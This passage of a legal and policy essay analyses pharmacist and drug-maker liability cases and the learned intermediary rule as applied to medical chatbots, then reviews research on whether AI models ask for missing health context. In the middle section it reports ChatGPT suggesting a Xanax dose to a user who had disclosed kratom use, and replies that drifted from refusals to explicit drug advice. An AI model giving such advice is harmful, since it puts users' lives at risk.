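Sometimes the important fact is a pattern, such as how often a customer refills a prescription. Patrick McLaughlin, an Indiana man with a back injury, was addicted to propoxyphene, the opioid in Darvon and Darvocet. In 1988 a Hooks drugstore gave him 1,072 tablets in 24 refills, a 188-day supply that he finished in 62 days. That is about three times the prescribed rate, though the court put it at almost two and a half. After his doctor stopped the prescriptions, his wife found him holding a shotgun to his head. He survived and sued Hooks.

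In *Hooks SuperX, Inc. v. McLaughlin*, Justice Sullivan (1994) held that when a customer refills a dangerous drug unreasonably fast, the pharmacist must stop refilling it until the doctor gives explicit directions. The court considered the relationship between pharmacist and customer, the foreseeability of addiction, and public policy. It also noted that the store's computer already showed a customer's refill history, so the duty would place little burden on the pharmacy. Filling a prescription early is not always a breach, because the customer may be travelling or recovering from surgery, and the pharmacist may consider the customer's explanation.

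Under this duty, the pharmacist must not only warn but also check with the doctor and withhold the drug in the meantime. The suspicion still comes from the pharmacy's own records. Not every state would go as far, and an Illinois appeals court refused to make a pharmacy warn about taking the drug Reglan for too long. According to The National Law Review's *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn*, the court distinguished *Happel* because the pharmacy in that case actually knew about a customer's allergies.

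### Answers that look complete

A pharmacy can also take on a duty that the law would not otherwise impose. Robert Cottam collected the antidepressant trazodone from a CVS pharmacy in Massachusetts and, on his account, received only a short printed list of side effects, such as drowsiness and dizziness. A longer form, which company policy required for new prescriptions, also included an instruction to report painful erections. Cottam woke with an erection that didn't subside and waited about thirty hours before seeing a doctor, though ideally he should have gone within six. Surgery left him permanently impotent.

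In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), Justice Cowin agreed with the traditional rule that pharmacies generally need not warn about side effects. But a patient could reasonably have read CVS's short form as a complete list of side effects, so CVS had assumed a duty to make it complete. A single sticker such as "Take with Food" would not have created the same duty, because nobody would mistake it for a full list. The court expressly did not address cases where a pharmacist knows of a special danger to a particular customer. The jury had put 51% of the blame on CVS and 49% on Cottam, who received $357,000 after his share was deducted.

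The opinion also describes *Baker v. Arbor Drugs* (1996), a case about a pharmacy that had advertised a computer system for detecting harmful drug interactions. The Michigan court held that the advertising created a duty to use the system with care.

If a chat application asks about allergies and kidney disease and then gives a dose of sildenafil, a user might reasonably think that it has checked everything important. Under *Cottam*'s reasoning, because the screening looks thorough, the company could also have a duty to ask about nitrates. A company whose application gives a dose without asking anything has led users to expect less. As with *Happel*, a company that does more to check for dangers may take on more liability.

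### The federal statute that tells pharmacists to ask

The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990, known as OBRA '90, goes further than any of these opinions. It makes states set standards for pharmacists who serve patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Pharmacists must offer to discuss the drug and make a reasonable effort to "obtain, record, and maintain" information about the patient, including a comprehensive list of medicines and significant medical history, such as diseases, known allergies and drug reactions. Most states extended the counselling requirements to all patients.

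Nitroglycerin belongs on that list of medicines. Pharmacists have a duty to ask patients for this information, but they only have to make a reasonable effort, and patients may not answer fully.

A pharmacist's breach of OBRA '90 does not necessarily entitle a patient to damages. Kevin Curry went to Rose Drugs in Dardanelle, Arkansas, as a first-time customer in August 2005. Pharmacy records showed prescriptions for six drugs, including oxycodone, methadone and diazepam. He died two days later from mixed drug intoxication combined with alcohol. His estate relied on OBRA '90, among other rules, to argue that the pharmacy should have warned him, refused to fill the prescriptions or questioned the doctor. Justice Corbin (2011) held for the majority in *Kowalski v. Rose Drugs of Dardanelle, Inc* that Congress had not created a civil duty that would support such a suit. The opinion followed a Florida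 appeals court, which had described the act as mainly regulating how states receive federal money.

Two justices dissented. One, Robert Brown, complained that the majority expected pharmacists to act as "robots".

Other courts make more use of the rules. In *Horner v. Spalitto* (1999), as Corbin acknowledges, a Missouri court relied on state counselling regulations adopted because of OBRA '90 when it considered what a pharmacist owed a customer. In a 2011 case about OsmoPrep, a bowel-cleansing drug, the Indiana Court of Appeals held that pharmacy statutes and regulations help define a pharmacist's duty of care but don't create it by themselves. The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court reverses summary judgment for pharmacist, CVS* reports that the court reversed a ruling for CVS because the pharmacist already had information that called for professional judgment. Nevada's court left the point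 open in Klasch's case because neither side had argued it.

A breach of OBRA '90 therefore doesn't by itself entitle a patient to damages. In a state like Missouri or Indiana, a patient could still use the related state rules as evidence of what a careful pharmacist would have asked. Arizona may be the most open to this. Owen's *The Pharmacist's Duty to Warn* describes a 1994 decision there, *Lasley v. Shrake's Country Club Pharmacy*, which recognised a general duty of care and sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the pharmacy had met it. Under that approach, an expert could testify that a competent pharmacist always asks about nitrates, and a jury could agree.

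### A chatbot in the pharmacist's place

A 2026 law review essay argues that pharmacist law already contains the rules chatbots need when discussing drugs. Its central example is Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced. Just after midnight on May 31, 2025, Nelson asked ChatGPT whether Xanax, a sedative, would relieve his nausea. He had told it that he had taken fifteen grams of kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous, then suggested a dose of Xanax to take if the symptoms felt intense and offered more help. Hours later he died of central nervous system depression, with kratom, Xanax and alcohol in his body. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026.

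The essay draws on *Happel* for a duty to warn based on known facts, and it points out that giving a warning is even less of a burden for software than making a telephone call is for a pharmacist. It uses *Cottam* for a duty to give complete information once the system starts answering, and *Hooks* for a duty to refuse what is clearly dangerous and to notice a pattern of growing risk. Nelson had been using ChatGPT for eighteen months, and according to the essay, ChatGPT's replies had moved from refusals to explicit drug advice.

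This is a reasonable use of the cases, but it concerns a fact that Nelson had already disclosed. ChatGPT even gave the kind of warning that *Happel* requires. Its mistake was to suggest a dose after the warning. A toxicologist who reviewed the exchange said he would never recommend any dose of another such depressant to someone using kratom. *Cottam* fits that mistake better, since the dose may have led Nelson to think that ChatGPT had already taken the danger into account.

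The alcohol is more relevant to missing context, because the essay gives his blood alcohol level as 0.125 but doesn't say whether he had told ChatGPT that he had been drinking. If he hadn't, a question about what else he had taken that night might have shown that he needed urgent help. Yet the essay's own version of a safe reply would refuse to give a dose, explain the interaction, provide contact details for Poison Control and disclose that ChatGPT is an AI, without asking him anything. The essay also cites OBRA '90 for its counselling requirement but leaves out the part about obtaining a patient's history, which would have supported a duty to ask.

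Another difficulty with the analogy is that pharmacists are licensed. They train, pass examinations and answer to a state board, and in *Riff* other members of the profession testified about what a careful pharmacist would have done. No profession sets a comparable standard for chatbots. *Cottam* partly avoids this problem. The court did not need an expert, because jurors could judge for themselves whether an ordinary patient would have taken the list as complete.

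A chatbot may also have no record of the user. Nelson had a long history with ChatGPT, but *Happel* and *Hooks* give very little protection to someone who opens a new application and types one question. For privacy reasons, the essay recommends that companies keep only the data they need for immediate safety. This would make the problem worse, because the essay's reading of *Hooks* depends on a system noticing a pattern that may take months to appear. A company that deletes old conversations would have more need to ask again.

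There may also be no prescriber to call. *Happel* and *Klasch* allow the pharmacist to warn either the doctor or the patient, and a chatbot can at least warn the patient. But *Hooks* requires the pharmacist to hold back the drug until a doctor decides, and a chatbot can't do that. It can hold back its advice, but the user may already have the tablets.

When no doctor is involved, courts also lose their main stated reason for limiting pharmacists' duties, which is that someone better placed has already weighed the risks. A federal court in Utah considered such a case in 2014, over a pharmacist's allegedly bad advice about Sudafed, a non-prescription decongestant. According to the case summary in Midpage's *Whiting v. Rite Aid Corp*, the court held that the pharmacist owed a duty of care when advising on non-prescription drugs and could not rely on the learned intermediary rule.

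## Does the learned intermediary rule fit AI?

Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber. Pharmacists have borrowed this rule. A model provider could similarly argue that it supplied a general tool with proper documentation, and that someone better placed to judge stood between the tool and the injured user. Whether this argument works depends on who the intermediary was and what they could do.

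The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967; other courts usually date it to 1966), which upheld an $80,000 award against the drug maker. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a drug doctors used for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her retinas. Sterling Drug argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people would have. Earlier decisions had accepted this argument for products sold in shops, partly because a warning on the packet helps only people who already know about their allergy. The court said prescription drugs are different because the buyer also has a doctor. Nobody could predict which patients Aralen would harm, but a doctor who knew about the side effect could watch for early symptoms.

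Sterling also blamed her doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature, including the company's own. The court held that if Sterling had failed to make reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, it was liable whatever they did. Sterling had revised a product card in 1960, but the jury could find that doctors rarely looked at those cards, and Sterling didn't send a letter to all doctors until January 1963. A model provider that puts its warnings deep in a technical document has a similar problem, because deployers may not read them.

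The modern form of the rule is in section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The Institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow this summary of US law. A drug or device maker must give reasonable warnings to the prescribers and other health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. If the maker knows, or has reason to know, that those providers won't be in that position, it must warn the patient, even if a professional is involved.

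The Washington Supreme Court explained the reasons for the rule in *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2022). Doctors use independent judgment, based on what they know about the drug and the patient. Patients rely mainly on that judgment, doctors decide what to tell them, and drug makers have trouble reaching patients directly. The rule therefore makes sense if the intermediary understands the product, knows the patient, has received an adequate warning and can withhold the product.

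If the maker's warning to the doctor is inadequate, the patient can sue the maker over it. But the inadequate warning doesn't give the maker a separate duty to warn the patient, as Justice Groban explained for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024). When no doctor is making a decision about the individual patient, the maker can have a duty to warn the patient directly. The vaccine cases are the main examples.

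### Vaccines without a doctor

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, paid 25 cents for a dose of Wyeth's oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so the organisers had a pharmacist run the clinic.

Six months earlier, the US Surgeon General had reported that the vaccine carried a risk for adults of less than one case per million doses. The predicted rate of natural polio among people over 20 that year was 0.9 per million, so for Davis the vaccine was about as risky as going without it. Wyeth had told the local medical society about the report and put a leaflet in every 100-dose bottle. The society checked with the Surgeon General's office and went ahead, with posters urging people to "KO Polio". The pharmacist wasn't told of the risk and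 didn't read the leaflet.

In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968), Judge Merrill held for the majority that warning the medical society was not enough. The clinic gave the vaccine to anyone who came, without a physician weighing the risks for each person. Wyeth therefore had to make sure that warnings reached the public, either by giving them itself or by obliging the society to do so. Wyeth had also taken an active part in the campaign, which one of its salesmen managed, and it knew that the warnings weren't getting through. Judge Hamlin dissented, reasoning that Wyeth had passed on the report and the society was in charge from then on.

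The medical society met most of the conditions for a learned intermediary. It understood vaccines, had the warning, and could have cancelled the clinics. But Wyeth's defence failed because the society made one decision for everybody and knew nothing about Glynn Davis. This will matter for companies that deploy AI to thousands of strangers.

Six years later, another federal appeals court followed *Davis* in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*. According to the LSU Law Center's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations*, a nurse gave a young girl the vaccine at a county clinic with no physician present. Unlike the pharmacist in Montana, the nurse said she had read the leaflet, but she didn't pass on the warning. The girl developed polio about two weeks later.

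Rulings like these attracted strong criticism. A 1985 article in the magazine *Regulation*, now in the Cato Institute's online archive, argued that a few judges were threatening public health to give a windfall to a small number of badly injured people. If vaccine makers have to pay for every rare injury, they may stop making vaccines, and AI companies could stop answering useful medical questions for the same reason. But *Davis* didn't require vaccine makers to pay for every rare injury. Merrill questioned whether everyone hurt by a drug should be able to recover from its maker, and Wyeth could have met the duty he described with better posters or a form for people to read and sign.

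### Advertising to patients

Drug companies now routinely advertise to patients. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), a case about the contraceptive implant Norplant, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company that markets a drug directly to consumers can't rely solely on having warned patients' doctors. As the Washington Supreme Court recounts, the New Jersey judges thought that advertising treats patients as participants in the choice of drug, and that companies with large advertising budgets could hardly claim to have no way of reaching patients.

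No other state's highest court has followed New Jersey in adopting that exception. The Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt it in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), where a patient had watched the drug maker's video during treatment that her doctor had already prescribed. In 2007, West Virginia's highest court went further than New Jersey and rejected the learned intermediary rule altogether, partly because of consumer advertising, but the legislature restored it by statute in 2016. In 2022, the Washington judges described the rule as universal in the United States, in one form or another.

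The Washington case was about Cialis, a drug of the same type as sildenafil. David Dearinger had a stroke less than two hours after taking it and argued that Eli Lilly, which advertised to consumers, should have warned him directly. The court agreed that drug makers could easily reach patients but refused to make an exception to the rule. In its view, state law already regulated drug warnings and advertising well enough, and the reasons for the rule still held. Patients can't lawfully get Cialis unless a doctor prescribes it. Doctors can also fit a warning to the patient, which drug makers can't do "because they do not know consumers' medical information".

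One justice agreed with the result but not with the assumption that all doctors understand complex drug information better than all patients. The justice pointed out that many websites explain this information in plain language.

### A doctor's order instead of a prescription

In June 2026, an Illinois appeals court extended the rule to a product that doesn't need a prescription, a cow's-milk formula for premature babies (*Watson v. Mead Johnson*). A boy born more than two months early spent all 25 days of his life in intensive care, where he developed a serious intestinal disease called necrotizing enterocolitis. A jury had awarded $60 million to his mother, who said the maker should have warned her that the formula increased his risk of the disease.

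The appeals court reversed the verdict and held that the maker owed its duty to the doctors. The doctors had ordered the formula after assessing the baby, and hospital staff had fed it to him through a tube. Yeary, who writes for defence lawyers, believes this is the first appellate ruling on the question and argues that the rule has always depended on what happens in the clinic, not on how regulators classify the product.

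That reasoning should help companies that sell AI tools to hospitals, since it doesn't require a tool to resemble a drug. But the ruling has limits. The law firm AGG's *Illinois Appellate Court Extends Learned Intermediary Doctrine, Overturns $60 Million NEC Verdict* notes that the mother didn't choose, buy or give the formula herself. The court also cited with approval a decision that refused to apply the rule where a doctor had only recommended something the patient could have bought anyway. So a doctor who suggests that a patient ask a chatbot probably doesn't become a learned intermediary for the chatbot's answers.

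AGG expects a retrial, at which the mother could still argue that the maker failed to warn the doctors. That may be hard because one of the doctors testified that he knew formula carried a higher risk than breast milk, and that he didn't rely on labels when deciding what to feed babies. In a separate case, the first federal trial over such formula, a jury rejected a claim that the same company had inadequately warned doctors, according to Law360's *Mead Johnson Prevails In 1st Formula MDL Trial*.

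### Would a better warning have changed anything?

A patient who proves that the warning was inadequate still has to show that a better one would have prevented the injury. States disagree about whose decision the better warning would have had to change.

Michelle Himes had severe depression, and at least nine drugs had failed to help. She then had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the patient's head to cause a seizure. She says the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, never warned her doctor of those risks. Her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if Somatics had warned him. A federal trial judge thought her case failed because of that testimony.

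The California Supreme Court disagreed. Himes can succeed by proving that her doctor would have relayed a stronger warning to her, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment even though the doctor still recommended it. Groban reasoned that if only the doctor's decision counted, asking for the patient's informed consent would be pointless. The test is objective because an injured patient will nearly always believe in hindsight that she would have said no, but it still takes her own circumstances into account. In an earlier case, a man whose mobility depended on his arms could persuade a jury that a prudent person in his position would have refused a procedure that might tear his shoulder.

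Groban accepted that a prudent patient would rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that a doctor thought necessary to save her life. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court makes it easier to state a case* (2024) reports that a federal appeals court then set aside the judgment for Somatics and told the trial judge to reconsider.

Dearinger was less successful. His urologist had prescribed 20 mg Cialis tablets in 2007 and switched him to a daily 5 mg dose in 2015. By March 2017 he no longer saw the urologist, and his primary care doctor renewed the 5 mg prescription, but Dearinger soon stopped taking it. In January 2018 he took one of the old 20 mg tablets and had a stroke, according to Hollingsworth LLP's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026).

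In *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2026), an unpublished ruling that doesn't bind later courts, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Dearinger, a patient who had been prescribed Cialis. The urologist who prescribed it testified that a stronger warning would not have changed his decision. Dearinger's primary care doctor testified that, with a stronger warning, he would not have prescribed Cialis to someone with Dearinger's family history of bleeding in the brain. The judges held that only the urologist's testimony mattered because he had prescribed the drug. They predicted that Washington would not require drug makers to warn doctors who treat the patient but don't prescribe the drug.

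Hollingsworth LLP, a firm that sides with the manufacturers here, defends this outcome because the prescribing doctor is best placed to weigh the risks for the patient. That is reasonable as a general rule but describes this case poorly. The urologist hadn't seen Dearinger for at least nine months, and the primary care doctor was the one who could have told him to throw away the old tablets. The Restatement also covers "other health-care providers" in a position to reduce the risk, which arguably fits the primary care doctor better. In California, Dearinger could at least have tried to prove that the urologist would have passed on the stronger warning, and that a prudent man with his family history would then not have taken the tablet.

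Both cases are about warnings, and a plaintiff who claims that somebody should have asked a question has more to prove. The man with nitroglycerin has to prove that he would have answered truthfully, that the application would have recognised nitroglycerin as a nitrate, and that he would then have decided not to take the tablet. The objective test from *Himes* would help him prove the last point, since few prudent people would risk a heart attack for the tablet, but it wouldn't help him prove that he would have told the truth. Groban also limited the test to warnings about prescription drugs and medical devices, so a court may not apply it to a chat application.

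A claim against the model provider may also require proof that a better warning would have made a difference. Suppose the provider should have warned the pharmacy chain that its model gives doses without asking about other medicines. If the chain's managers testify that they would have launched the application unchanged, the provider can argue, as Eli Lilly did, that the warning would not have mattered. This argument gets stronger the more careless the deployer is. *Himes* is only a partial answer to it, because the court expressly left open what happens when a doctor never reads the warnings.

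### AI that advises a clinician

The rule fits best when AI advises a doctor, for example by suggesting a dose inside a hospital's record system. The doctor can examine the patient, read the chart and ignore the suggestion. Etkin and Joralemon think the rule may still protect the developer from failure-to-warn claims here. They add that the FDA assumes clinicians supervise the system's use, both in its guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices and in its January 2026 revised guidance on decision-support software.

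The main objection is that the doctor may not understand the product. Etkin and Joralemon cite *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* (2025), by the law professor Charlotte Tschider, on whether a doctor can meaningfully act as an intermediary when the system's reasoning is opaque. A defender of the rule could reply that doctors often prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. But a drug's known dangers fit on a label and change slowly, while an AI system may make different mistakes in different cases, and its maker can quickly replace the model.

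When the problem is missing context, a model's opacity matters less than it first seems. A doctor can notice that the input left out the patient's heart medicines without knowing how the model arrived at "50 mg". The doctor does need a plain list of the facts the system used and a warning about the ones it doesn't check for. If the provider supplies both, the doctor can ask for the missing information.

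Knowing the patient could become the harder condition to meet. If a hospital has an AI system take the history and a doctor only approves its summary, the doctor knows only what the system asked about. Doctors may also come under pressure to use the software because, as Etkin and Joralemon note, failing to consult these tools could become malpractice as they improve. A doctor who expects to have to justify every disagreement with the software may be less willing to overrule it.

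The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Senate in June 2025, would turn part of this arrangement into a statute. It would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when a learned professional, such as a licensed doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. The protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card (a summary of how the model was built and tested) and a specification of how the model should behave, and give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failures. Developers would have 30 days to update this material after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure, whereas Sterling Drug took more than two years to send its letter to doctors after revising its product card.

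The bill is broader than the learned intermediary rule, which is a defense only to claims about warnings. Even if the doctor got perfect warnings, a patient may still be able to argue that a system that never asks about heart medicines is badly designed. The bill's immunity from civil liability for errors would probably end that claim too, leaving the patient with a claim against the doctor. The bill would not protect a company whose application talks to patients on its own. It will lapse with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

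### AI that advises a patient

Etkin and Joralemon argue that there is no longer a basis for protecting the developer when AI advises a patient directly. Where no learned intermediary exists, courts have consistently held that a manufacturer owes its duty to the patient. Etkin and Joralemon consider it unsettled whether strict product liability, negligence or something else will govern these developers.

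The companies could answer that sildenafil is a prescription drug, so the man with nitroglycerin did have a doctor, or should have had one. That doctor is a learned intermediary for the tablets, so Pfizer, which made Viagra, can still point to the warnings it gave prescribers. But the doctor never saw the application's reply and couldn't have stopped it. Someone who already has the tablets at home, like Dearinger, may want only advice about them, which is available without a prescription.

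The Washington court's reasoning in *Dearinger* is also awkward for these companies. The court excused drug makers from warning patients individually because drug makers don't know anyone's medical history. A chat application, unlike a television advertisement, can ask about a user's history and fit the warning to the answer. So one of the better reasons for excusing drug makers is a reason to expect more from chatbots. Being able to ask doesn't by itself create a legal duty to elicit, but it makes the comparison with advertising much weaker.

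Etkin and Joralemon's most practical suggestion is that a careful doctor may soon have to ask patients whether they have used a chatbot for advice about their medicines or symptoms. They base this on ordinary malpractice law, because the learned intermediary rule concerns manufacturers' duties. Doctors already have to ask what a patient is taking, but that question does not cover a drug the patient is considering, a diagnosis the patient has reached with a chatbot's help, or some cases where a patient has stopped a prescribed drug on a chatbot's advice.

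Some evidence suggests that doctors are missing their patients' use of AI. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults that Etkin and Joralemon cite, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. That is about 7% of everyone surveyed, at a time when far fewer people used chatbots. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 30% believed that most patients use AI, but 29% had never had a patient mention it.

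Asking patients about chatbots takes little time and would probably catch some dangerous mistakes, but the law may not require doctors to do it. A court would want expert evidence about what careful doctors do, and if few of them ask yet, it is hard to call a doctor who doesn't ask negligent. Asking also can't reveal what a patient will type into a chatbot months later. If asking does become standard, AI companies will blame doctors who forget, although *Sterling* suggests that a company that failed in its own duty can't escape liability by blaming the doctor.

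Utah's pilots raise the possibility that the software itself could be the intermediary. Etkin and Joralemon set aside the state's prescription renewals because they raise licensing questions. But a system that prescribes acne treatments could have the full label available, ask the patient about other medicines and refuse to prescribe. On paper, it meets the conditions better than the pharmacist in West Yellowstone did. But the courts in these cases assumed a human professional whom a patient can sue and a board can discipline, so a drug maker would be unwise to rely on the software and leave the patient without a warning.

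### A deployer in the middle

The pharmacy chain in the sildenafil example does stand between the model provider and the man. It can read the provider's documentation, test the model and decide what the application may discuss, and it could stop the application from giving doses at all. So the chain might understand the product well enough, and it can certainly withhold the product.

The chain employs pharmacists and may even have this man's nitroglycerin on file, but no pharmacist reads the conversation and the application can't see the file. The chain made its decisions months earlier, for every future user at once, without any knowledge of him. The medical society in *Davis* was in the same position, even though its members were doctors. A company with no clinical skill and no patient record has a much weaker claim to be a learned intermediary than that society had, and its model provider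 should not expect the rule to protect it from liability.

A different deployer could qualify, such as a telehealth company that has a doctor check each reply against the patient's history before sending it. That doctor makes the individual decision that was missing in Montana. Hiring a medical director to approve the system prompt once doesn't supply that decision, because the director never meets the patient either.

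A provider may still have other defences, such as the rules on component parts and sophisticated buyers, which don't depend on anyone knowing the patient. A deployer can be a sophisticated buyer of software without knowing anything about angina. Groban carefully distinguished the rule about sophisticated intermediaries from the one for drugs.

*Davis* also suggests what a provider could do when its customer isn't a learned intermediary. Wyeth could have warned people itself or made the medical society promise to do so. Similarly, a model provider could train the model to ask about heart medicines or require deployers to make their applications ask. Requiring it by contract is cheaper, but the court ruled against Wyeth partly because the company knew the warnings weren't reaching anyone. A provider that knows a deployer is ignoring the requirement would be in a similarly weak position.

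## Do AI systems ask for missing facts, and does it help?

A question about heart medicines protects the man with nitroglycerin only if the AI system asks it, he answers, and his answer changes the advice. In the first step, called *context-seeking*, the AI system asks the user for relevant facts before or while it answers. Researchers have tested each step, often on models that newer ones have since replaced. None of the researchers tracked anyone's health afterwards.

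### Spotting a gap and asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each of three screen versions. The models answered the questions in one test and only had to judge whether each question was ambiguous in another.

Nine of the ten models called between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous. When they had to answer, none of the ten asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Results for five of the models show how wide the gap was:

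| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

The word "knowing" in the paper's title overstates what some of these models can do. Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell clear questions from ambiguous ones, calling the clear ones ambiguous almost as often. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most questions, but it asked people who didn't need to be asked about as often as people who did. The evidence that models don't ask is stronger. Even GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could tell the difference to some extent, nearly always answered without asking.

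Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages generally made them ask even less. If drug labels have the same effect, a pharmacy chain that supplies its application with the sildenafil label to make it more accurate might also make it less likely to ask. (The label would at least put the nitrate warning in front of the model.)

The models in this test are old, none newer than GPT-4.1, and were instructed to answer. A wrong guess about an actress is also harmless. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) uses questions whose answers depend on the missing details. Its benchmark, AskBench, includes 400 exam-style questions in medicine, science, mathematics and general reasoning, from which an AI model has removed important facts or made them vague. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes a question about "a patient"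 with chest pain. The model under test has three turns and must answer by the last one. If it asks for a detail, a second AI model playing the user supplies it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 obtained every missing detail in only about 12% of cases. Gemini answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 93% on the complete versions of the four benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 answered 50%, compared with 82%. The 12% measure is strict, because a model that asks about three out of four details gets no credit. The researchers also checked 50 of the lists of missing details and found that about one in ten was incomplete or unclear.

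Zhao and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to ask for missing details, and its results on mathematics are the best evidence here that asking improves answers. Training raised its score on complete problems only from 76% to 78%, but on problems with details removed, its score rose from 42% to 73%. Most of that larger gain probably came from asking, since the model had barely improved at mathematics.

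The same model also asked unnecessary questions. On a separate set of clear tasks, it answered straight away only 62.5% of the time, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 always did. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only eight tasks, so the difference may be just three tasks. Still, a system that learns to ask will sometimes annoy users who have already given enough information.

### What newer models do

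Several medical benchmarks from summer 2026 include more recent models. *PSEBench* (2026) tests models on sorting reports of patient-safety incidents. In 1,362 of its cases, a needed fact is missing and the model has an explicit option to ask for it. Models in the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 lines asked roughly one question per case, about as many as the task required. Three models built for medicine almost never asked. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, usually asked four or more questions but rarely asked about the missing fact.

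This is much better than the trivia results, but the tests aren't equivalent. Including "ask" in a model's list of permitted actions is a strong hint that asking may be appropriate, and the model doesn't get that hint in an ordinary chat.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a much smaller test that comes closer to the man's situation. One patient, who was vomiting and had diabetes, revealed medical facts only when the model asked about them. In one of three ordinary conversations, the diabetes came up before the patient announced an unsafe plan. In three more conversations, the models had extra instructions on how to handle the consultation, and the diabetes didn't come up at all. Another patient had calf pain after a long car ride, and the car ride came up in all six conversations about that patient.

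The difference makes sense because calf pain after a long journey is a textbook sign of a blood clot, so the symptom suggests the question. Vomiting has many causes, so to ask about diabetes, a model has to consider what would make its usual advice dangerous for this person. Sildenafil and nitrates are a well-known dangerous combination, so a model might do better with the man's question than with the vomiting patient. However, three conversations in each group are too few to estimate any rate reliably.

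Models also miss facts when they have plenty of time to ask. *ELICITED* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.6, using health records. After ten rounds of questions, the models had collected 58% to 68% of the relevant facts. A separate score, apparently for medical history, ranged from 43% to 57%. GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model, had the highest coverage, and GPT-5.6 was not in the top three. Models that mixed specific and open-ended questions tended to collect more facts, although the mixture may not be the reason. Ancier, the doctor who lost his licence in Washington, had asked only an open-ended question about medical history.

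Simply telling a model to ask questions may make its advice worse. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites a result from MediQ, a 2024 benchmark in which models could request more information about a patient. Prompting the models directly to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses less accurate. Those models are also old, but the result is a reason to measure the quality of the final advice as well as the number of questions.

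Recent models also score well overall on broader health benchmarks, though these scores don't measure how well a model asks for missing facts. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) scores conversations on six dimensions, and the best four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, came near the maximum on most dimensions. Their pass rates on triage, which is deciding how urgently a patient needs care, ranged from 76% to 88%. On *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 mental health conversations, the best models scored 0.61 to 0.63 overall.

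OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists asking for relevant context as one of the improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant. This claim, which is the company's description of its own product, is consistent with the PSEBench results, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT asks about a dangerous fact when the user hasn't hinted at it.

### How people react to the questions

Companies may worry that users want an answer and will resent being asked questions first. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which Google researchers tested this with 163 people, all of whom brought their own health questions. The first three studies were rounds of interviews with 10, 11 and 12 people, and the fourth was a comparison with 130.

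In the first round, eight of the ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for several turns before answering, rather than one that answered immediately and then asked questions. One participant said it was more like talking to a doctor. All ten answered at least some of its questions.

In the second round, the assistant gave longer answers and put its questions in the middle or at the end. Only one of ten participants directly answered any of them. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others didn't think they needed to reply. One took them as "rhetorical questions to consider". So a chat log can contain an application's question about heart medicines that the user never understood they were meant to answer.

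In the third round, the researchers put the answer in a separate column so that only the questions appeared in the main conversation. Six people preferred this layout and four preferred a single column. The researchers used two columns for Wayfinding AI, the assistant in the final study.

In that study, 130 participants each used the Wayfinding AI and a baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, without knowing which was which. In the conversations participants chose to share, the Wayfinding AI's first reply contained a specific clarifying question 88% of the time, compared with 8% for the baseline. Participants preferred the Wayfinding AI for helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it fit their situation and how well it understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which assistant they would use next time.

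The conversations were also somewhat longer, averaging 4.5 turns compared with 3.7. Most of the difference came from people trying to find the cause of a symptom. For other questions, such as how to manage a known condition, the two assistants' conversations didn't differ significantly in length. The man's question about dose is one of these, so he may be less patient than the average suggests.

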